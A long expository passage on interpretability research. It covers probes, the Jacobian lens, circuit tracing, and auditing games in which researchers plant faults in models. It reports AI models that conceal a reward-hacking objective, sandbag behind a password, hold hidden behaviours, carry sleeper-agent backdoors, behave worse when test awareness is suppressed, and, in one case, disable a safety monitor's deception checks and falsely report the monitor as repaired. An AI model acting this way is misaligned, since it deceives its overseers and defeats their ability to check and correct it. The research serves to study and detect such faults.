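The network with a long record did have a readable model of orbits, though a different one from the model people had looked for. It also gave the more accurate forecasts. The simulated orbits were simpler than in the earlier study, with the same gravitational pull from every star, so this result doesn't establish what the original network contained. But it suggests that a flat verdict of "no world-model" was hasty.

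Tests on ordinary orbits wouldn't reveal the difference between the two models. If another star passed nearby and pulled the planet off course, a network that relied on ellipses couldn't account for it. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based model could handle situations very unlike its training data.

### Possibilities, plans and separate world-models

In all these experiments, the network's input so far determined the true state. Often the input is consistent with several states, and a good predictor has to keep track of the set of possible states, sometimes called a belief state. The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues tested this with puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 2" leaves two arrangements, and "B is two seats away from C" leaves the same two. A language model that tracks the possibilities should therefore accept the same further statements after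 either one.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this consistency test. The model dates from 2023, and the test examined only its outputs, so the result doesn't show whether its activations contained the set of possible arrangements.

The taxi network found the best route to almost anywhere without a coherent map, so a system's good plans are poor evidence that an analyst will find an orderly model behind them. Networks that play to win do show signs of strategic knowledge. Nanda and colleagues cite studies that found recognisable chess and Hex concepts in AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Li and colleagues changed the squares of their Othello boards one at a time to see which ones affected the chosen move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the discs that made the move legal. In the network trained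 on championship games, discs all over the board had an effect, as they would for an expert player. This suggests that the network had learned strategy, although it doesn't show that it looked ahead.

An analyst who knows where a world-model is may still need to work out what it consists of. The location is clear in agents with a separate world-model, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's or two later ones that Liu and colleagues mention, PlaNet and Dreamer, which learn compact models of their surroundings from raw pixels and plan with them. It was also clear in the orbit networks, which only predicted the next position, yet it took carefully chosen probes to find out whether their world-model consisted of ellipses or forces. The theorem that capable agents contain world-models doesn't help with this, because it concerns what can be learned from the agents' choices.

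### Words a language model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens and applies it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models. The method turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to specify in advance which properties to look for.

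To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations h at one layer alters the activations h′ at the last layer, for the current word and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

They then multiply a particular set of activations by J and apply the model's usual final step, which converts activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Averaging matters because a concept may influence the output in a single prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. The averaged result is closer to the model's general readiness to mention the concept.

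When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Sonnet 4.5 wrote out the numbers, while the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other inputs, the lens picked up a bug in some code, the function of a protein given only as a sequence, and a suspicion that some search results contained planted instructions.

Besides reading these representations, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them. The model could still write fluently and take in its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The representations also connect with the model's weights more broadly than others do, as if many parts of the model wrote to them and read from them. This gives some support to Ruthenis's prediction that the parts of a complex system would come to share a common format. However, he expected the format to cover the whole world-model, and Gurnee and colleagues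 found that most of the model's features lie outside these representations.

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison for general readers. The study takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic was examining its own model, but it asked for outside opinions. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists two of the scientists who developed the theory among the commentators.

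In alignment tests, the lens showed "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's answer contained nothing so explicit, and "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test. Removing these signs of recognition sometimes made the model behave maliciously. The findings resemble those of Anthropic's earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5, but this time the researchers didn't have to specify test awareness in advance.

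A list of words is much less than a world-model. A reader who sees "leverage" on the list can't tell who has it over whom, or whether the model is planning to use it or to warn somebody. There is also no equivalent of the true Othello board, so nobody can calculate what the list should have contained and count the mistakes. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. Its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. An extension covers some phrases, but a concept for which people have no word, like Christiano's exotic nanobots, would at best appear as the nearest concept that has one.

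### What a successful probe leaves open

The Othello network is about the best case for analysis. Probes read the board state from its activations almost perfectly, and editing that internal board changes the network's predicted moves as expected. Even so, Nanda and colleagues found evidence that the network doesn't always work out its moves from the board. They compared the first layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the predicted moves were all correct. If the moves always depended on the full board, the board would have to come first. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often as the game went on.

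One possible reason is that most of the empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network can use a shortcut. But editing the network's internal board in late positions still changed the moves, with 0.11 errors per position against 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use at least two methods. An analyst who had found the board and confirmed by editing that it mattered could easily have mistaken it for the whole explanation.

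The network's representation of the board may also be less orderly than the probes suggest. Vafa and colleagues cite a study which found that an Othello network's internal computations look like a bag of heuristics. Many narrow rules could produce an accurate board for most positions and a wrong one for positions the rules don't cover. A probe trained and tested on typical games would reveal few of these errors.

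If several descriptions can be read from the same activations, a probe can't determine which one the network uses. In the orbit network with a long record, probes recovered forces with an R² of about 0.9. Someone who hadn't considered ellipses might have concluded that the network had learned a slightly inexact version of Newton's law. Probes for the current intersection did about as well on taxi networks that could fail after a few detours.

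Edits are better evidence than probes that a network uses a representation, but only for the cases the analyst tries, and they don't rule out a second method that gives the same answer. To find one, the analyst would have to follow the computation itself, as circuit tracing attempts to do. In the SmartVault, a probe might report the diamond's position correctly every time, and editing the network's representation of that position might usually change the plan. The plan that let the thief in could still come from a shortcut that didn't depend on the diamond's position.

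## How much of a large model present explanations account for

Circuit tracing is an attempt to follow a model's computation from the prompt to the next word of its output. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They also reported how often the method works, which gives a rough idea of how much of a language model such explanations cover.

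### A readable substitute

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word to another, and layers of neurons process the information at each word separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attention layers and replaces the neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which is more readable.

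Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at a time. But a sparse autoencoder only rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. "Cross-layer" means that a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Write x(k) for the activations that enter layer k, a(k) for the strengths of the features that read them, and ŷ(n) for the substitute's version of what the neurons in layer n put out:

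a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) × x(k))

ŷ(n) = D(1→n) × a(1) + D(2→n) × a(2) + … + D(n→n) × a(n)

E and D are tables of learned numbers. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training brings ŷ close to the neurons' real output while keeping the number of active features small. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word.

In the first test, the substitute for an 18-layer research model ran by itself, and its top choice of next word matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded trivially easy words, so the rate on ordinary text could be quite different. Haiku's substitute was probably less accurate, since its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

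### A graph for one prompt

A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is an unreliable guide to it, so the researchers make a corrected copy for each prompt they study. They calculate the substitute's error at every layer, e = y − ŷ, and add it back. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each word, at their values in the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

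The copy matches perfectly because adding e to ŷ gives y whatever ŷ is. It would match just as well if every feature were nonsense, so evidence that the features are right has to come from the later steps.

The researchers next draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the activation of the first feature multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 1.5, it contributes 3 to "say Austin". The sum of these contributions is the total input to "say Austin", which determines whether that feature switches on. Errors also contribute to other nodes, but the graph can't show what caused the errors.

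Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program deletes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or deleted nodes. A graph small enough to take in at a glance leaves out a good deal. People then label the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand. The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough.

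### Checking the graph on the original model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, prompted Haiku with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital. The attribution graph contained "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggested that Haiku had identified the state first.

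To check this, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. The "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. They then replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, much as editing the Othello network's board showed that the network uses the board.

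The graph also showed direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route. A probe for "Texas" would have missed the shortcut.

The checks don't always come out as predicted. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one group of features to work out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others to estimate the size of the sum. Combining the two gives 95. When Ameisen's team suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The explanation correctly predicts which digit will change, but doesn't reliably predict its new value.

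Broader tests gave similar results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the corrected copy and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually altered several features together and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect, so those successes came from a fairly lenient test.

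### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the published examples come from the successful quarter. They say that even in those examples, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The quarter and the 50% measure different things, and neither is the share of a model that researchers understand. Both figures date from 2025. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, doesn't trace how a model produces its words, so it doesn't update either figure.

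Attention causes many of the failures. Haiku correctly chose B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose B because a feature had marked it as the correct answer, but not how the model determined that B was correct. That step depends on which words the attention layers select, and the method takes those selections as given.

In other cases, errors make up most of the explanation. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data presumably contained little text like this. This failure matters for safety evaluation because people who attack a model often use strange inputs.

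A third problem is that the graph shows only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. If the model makes something up, an analyst needs to know why those features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out. The researchers could add them only if they already suspected what was missing.

These gaps make negative findings hard to interpret. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes activates features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", before it begins the second line. The researchers found features like this in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. An evaluator who looked for a harmful plan and found none would face the same uncertainty.

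### Doubts about features

Feature labels are unreliable even in arithmetic, where researchers can run every two-digit addition and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen's team first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", because text that activated it usually continued that way, but it detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. For concepts such as refusal, nobody can test every case, so similar mistakes are harder to notice.

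The dictionary may also divide concepts differently from the way people do. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the transcoder became larger. A larger dictionary therefore captures more of the computation but can make a broad concept harder to find.

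Sparse autoencoders have similar problems. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The probes also need very little compute. The result contributed to the team's later change of strategy.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that used sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on many datasets under difficult conditions. The autoencoder probes performed worse on average in every condition. Autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted the autoencoders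 to win, but each apparent advantage disappeared once they tried hard to build a strong competing method.

A probe is the better choice for detecting dangers that an evaluator already knows to look for, though sparse autoencoders may still help to suggest unexpected hypotheses, as Nanda thinks.

A more basic doubt is whether the dictionary reflects the model or just the training run that produced it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, an open language model, had only about 30% of their features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be read as a complete list of what the model uses. An evaluator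 who relies on one dictionary might therefore miss an important feature that another run would have produced.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers with random parameters. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained transformers. This is possible because a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, as the untrained Othello network did. A feature may therefore respond consistently to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing, so a sensible label is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Swapping Texas for California provides stronger evidence, because the swap could not make an untrained network output "Sacramento".

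### Two explanations for one lamp

More than one explanation may pass every intervention. Méloux and co-authors (2025) studied this with networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

A lamp on a staircase works this way. It lights when exactly one of its two switches is up. The swit positions are p and q, with 1 for up and 0 for down. A network could control the lamp with two sets of neurons, A and B, and light it if A + B is more than 0.5.

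| p | q | A: "at least one up" − "both up" | B: "only p up" + "only q up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

If an analyst deletes B, the network still gets all four cases right. The analyst can report that A controls the lamp and that the network compares "at least one" with "both". A colleague who deletes A can report, with equally good evidence, that B controls the lamp and that the network never considers "at least one". In this example, a more careful test would reveal both sets of neurons. Deleting only the "both up" neuron makes the lamp light when both switches are up, which the colleague's explanation doesn't predict.

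Méloux and co-authors found that several explanations of the same network could pass the tests researchers normally use. They tried two strategies. The first finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what that part computes. Several parts could reproduce the behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. The second strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network that behaves like it. Several algorithms could match the same network.

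For many purposes, a unique explanation may be unnecessary if people only want to predict and control a model. For a safety verdict, whether one is needed depends on whether all the explanations that fit the evidence agree about the danger. If a model is meant to guard a diamond and every explanation of its plan has it doing so, it doesn't matter which explanation is correct. If one of them has it opening the door for a thief, the analyst needs further tests. In a large model, nobody can list all the explanations to check whether they agree.

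### The search for circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. An exhaustive search for the smallest one would test every subset of neurons by switching off the rest and checking whether the behaviour survives. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, so testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask whether a cleverer method exists. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for many kinds of circuit. No known algorithm always solves such a problem correctly in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help, because they prove that several kinds of approximation are also intractable. Using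 a network with few layers doesn't help either.

The difficulty also depends on which inputs the circuit has to cover. Finding a small circuit that gives the same output as the model on one known input is NP-complete, though people can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it. Safety evaluators would usually want a circuit that matches the model on every possible input. Finding one is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may require a search through the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits often look faithful on the data that researchers used and then fail on other data.

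Some easier problems are still useful to solve. An analyst can delete neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, which takes at most one test per neuron. The neurons present just before the break form a working circuit, and the last one deleted is essential to it. The paper calls this a quasi-minimal circuit. It may include many neurons that do nothing, so it summarises the mechanism poorly. A popular program for finding circuits works in roughly this way, removing a component whenever doing so has little effect. That would explain why it gives interesting results but doesn't reliably find the smallest circuit.

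An analyst can also check for backup mechanisms if there are few candidate neurons. Checking whether a behaviour would survive the loss of each combination of neurons from a set of 20 takes about a million tests, which a computer can run for a small network.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. No efficient algorithm is likely to succeed on every network, including those designed to be difficult, but this doesn't determine how hard it is to analyse the networks that training produces. Engineers routinely solve large practical examples of NP-hard problems in timetabling and chip design. Adolfi and colleagues show that analysts can translate some circuit problems into satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, for which good software exists. They write that their results shouldn't paralyse work on interpretability.

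However, they know of no reason to assume that trained networks are easy to analyse. Training could produce helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often give unfaithful or conflicting circuits. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem because they rarely need the smallest circuit, and a developer can choose to train a network that is easier to analyse. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper from February 2026, pursues automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees despite these results.

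### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof tests an explanation more strictly than an intervention does, because anything the explanation leaves out weakens what can be proved. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and co-authors (2024) trained small transformers with a single attention layer to output the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove how often each network was right.

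There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ lists, which is too many to test in practice.

Understanding the network allows a much shorter proof. In an idealised version, the attention layer gives each number x in the list a share of attention proportional to e^(2x), and the network outputs the number whose copies have the largest total share. The hardest lists are those like 9, 8, 8, 8, with one copy of the largest number and three of the next number down. The network still outputs 9, because the 9 gets e², or about 7.4, times as much attention as each 8, which is more than the three 8s get together. All other lists are easier, so the network always outputs the largest number.

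This proof requires checking 64 scores, plus a 64 × 64 table to confirm that the network outputs the number it attends to. That is roughly 4,000 numbers, compared with the 16.8 million runs needed to try every list. Someone who didn't know that the network favours large numbers couldn't have identified the worst list, and would have had to try them all.

A trained network only approximately follows the rule. Suppose the score for x is 2x plus some unexplained error of at most E in either direction. If m is the largest number and y is any other in the list, the proof covers the list only if

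2(m − y) − 2E > ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The guaranteed accuracy is then the share of lists in which every number below the largest is far enough below it:

| Largest unexplained error E | Smallest gap the proof covers | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 93.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 88.1% |
| 10 | 11 | 50.7% |

The network may well be right on the remaining lists, but the proof doesn't show it.

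A large E can come from many small errors. Suppose the score contains 100 unexplained terms, each of size 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But the analyst can't assume this in the proof and has to allow for all 100 having the same sign, which makes E equal to 10 and reduces the guarantee to 50.7%. To do better, the analyst would have to examine the terms in detail, which would make the proof long again.

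Gross and co-authors tried 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The shortest proofs guaranteed correct answers on well under half of the lists, although the networks were right on almost all of them. Gross and co-authors identify the build-up of errors with no apparent structure as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

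Large models have many layers, and errors from one layer enter the next. Haiku's transcoder left a reconstruction error of about a fifth even though it had 30 million features. A worst-case bound that allowed for an error of that size at every layer would almost certainly be useless. An explanation can therefore be accurate enough to guide an edit that changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", but still much too inaccurate to prove anything about the model.

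### Networks with few connections

One response is to change the network so that less needs explaining. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025 by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes transformers trained with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so an analyst can follow them individually. Gao's claim that half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a simple behaviour was about these models.

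One such behaviour is closing quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of mark, single or double. In the sparse network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single. At the end of the quoted text, an attention channel uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, so the network outputs a matching mark. The network could still do the task when the researchers replaced every activation outside this circuit with its average, but not when they removed the circuit and kept the rest.

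The explanation uses the network's own neurons and weights rather than a transcoder, so there is no reconstruction error and no substitute that might work differently from the original. For the tasks the researchers chose, circuits in the sparse networks were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

Gao and co-authors estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. At a given size, removing more connections makes a network easier to understand but less capable. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than even GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

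Companies are unlikely to pay a hundred times as much for a model of the same quality, so the researchers also tried linking a sparse network to an ordinary one. They trained translations between the two networks' activations, so that changing a concept in the sparse network produced a corresponding change in the ordinary one. The results are preliminary. With this method, a developer could keep its ordinary model, but the analyst would again be studying a substitute and would have to show that the ordinary model works in the same way.

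## Tests in which analysts look for a fault planted in a model

An analyst who can explain only part of a model may still find a fault in it. Researchers use auditing games to measure how often this happens. A red team secretly plants a fault in a model, and a blue team tries to find it. The red team knows what the fault is, so it can mark the blue team's answer right or wrong, which nobody can do for a fault that arose by accident.

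*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) compares the flawed models to the mice in which biologists study human diseases. If developers have an argument that their models are safe, they can check whether the same argument would have wrongly led them to call a known dangerous model safe. Even without such an argument, they can use the flawed models as a concrete example of the risk.

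### A hidden objective

Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran the best-known of these tests in 2025. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the way training scores a model's answers, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model, and three discovered the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

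Some of the teams could use a sparse autoencoder and others couldn't. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with the autoencoder won, and that its one member in New York finished before the members on the Pacific coast had started work. Those members formed a separate team, which did less well. The result is encouraging for internal analysis, but with one model and four teams, nobody can tell how much of the speed came from the tool and how much from the person using it.

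People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that played the same game many times. It could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one demonstration, these tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and a direct check confirmed it.

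A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when another layer of software ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same model, so the rate might be lower on an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to finding the planted fault. The result is therefore little evidence of what an outside auditor could do with access to the model's internals but not its training data.

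Two other agents in the project relied on the models' behaviour. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looked for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to pick them out.

### Hidden abilities

A model might also conceal what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Each of those two scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when its prompt contained a secret password, showing that it had been underperforming without it. The red team also gave some models harmless oddities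 to attract false suspicion.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
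| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of style | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged only Oak correctly in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. The team's estimates may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident accusations, but the direction of the errors is clear. Yew was a copy of the honest model the team was using for comparison. The team expected better performance from a model of Yew's apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

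This game allows a direct comparison of internal and external methods. Transcripts and prompts didn't expose Cedar, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model that was doing its best. The deception probes did better. The blue team had trained them on simple statements by honest and dishonest characters, and they gave Cedar high scores on many tests, more consistently than they did for any other model.

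But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Baobab's harmless habits of style also set them off, and nobody found a clean way to correct for that. The probes didn't work on Oak, where their scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The team did notice this problem in advance, when they told Oak to sandbag and the scores didn't rise. Taylor and colleagues think a closer look at which words set off the probes would have justified more confidence, but not certainty.

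In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on one correct solution to a test question. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests, and the team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking test, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

This supports Hubinger's claim that training can remove a feigned inability, but it doesn't prove that the inability was feigned, because training can also improve an honest model. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Even Oak gained far more from training than the 13 points it gained from its password. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it.

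Training doesn't remove every planted fault. Hubinger describes "sleeper agents", models that his team had trained to put security holes in code when their input indicated that it was the following year. Further training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness didn't remove this behaviour.

After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and probes aimed directly at sandbagging. Both showed some promise, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, so the researchers don't consider the results strong evidence that the blue team would have won with these methods.

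### Fifty-six models with secret habits

Five models are too few to measure how often a method succeeds. The AuditBench collection has 56, all versions of the open language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally.

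Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of the model for each behaviour. They planted the behaviour with either sample conversations that displayed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. Attempts to get confessions from the models trained on documents succeeded about 51% of the time before the concealment training and about 2% of the time after the stronger version of it.

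An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best additional tools were external. In each of the top three, a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for the target:

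- 58.0% when the target continued plain text outside the chat format
- 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages instead of its own
- 51.6% when the helper supplied the first words of its answers

Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The agent often didn't bother to use them, or used them badly.

Internal tools gave mixed results. The next table shows how five of them changed the agent's success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

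| How researchers planted the behaviour | Concealment training | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The tools helped most on the easiest targets and made results worse on the models that had learned to hide their faults best. External tools also worked poorly on those models. On conversation models with stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

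Extra information can make an investigator worse, partly because false leads take up time. A tool that pushed the target's activations towards honesty led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Another reason is that the agent didn't always understand good evidence. One target wrote the answers to the tests into its code and presented it as a complete solution to an impossible problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles.

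The tools also had some successes. One document model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific laws came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, but in 15 with two of the external tools.

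These figures depend on both the tool and its user. A skilled person with a sparse autoencoder won Anthropic's game in a morning, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained little from one on most targets. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful packaging of tools may matter less as agents improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes getting exceptional gains for agents from internal tools as an open challenge.

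### Saboteurs in plain sight

Anthropic also tested the audit it runs on its own models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's checks for deception return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed.

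An automated agent tested the five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in real audits, had two hours to judge the results and identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others.

On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways.

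The audit used no internal analysis and didn't need any, because the sabotaging models did not try to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The experiment is good evidence that a behavioural audit would catch a model that sabotages openly. Treutlein and colleagues say the next tests should use models that conceal their aims or recognise audits.

### Internal analysis before release

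Developers have used internal analysis on models without planted faults. The clearest case is still Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model behaved worse in tests after researchers suppressed its representation of being tested. Nanda points out that such a study had only just become possible, because it needs a model capable enough to recognise that it is being tested.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its report that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or it might recognise misuse by using the thought "this could be a test", which it would also have when a real criminal asked for help. Suppression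 also reduced the model's remarks about being tested more than it reduced any unspoken awareness, so even the altered model may not have behaved as it would in real use.

The blogger kingjinsight reports a similar result in which Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, became more deceptive when researchers suppressed these representations.

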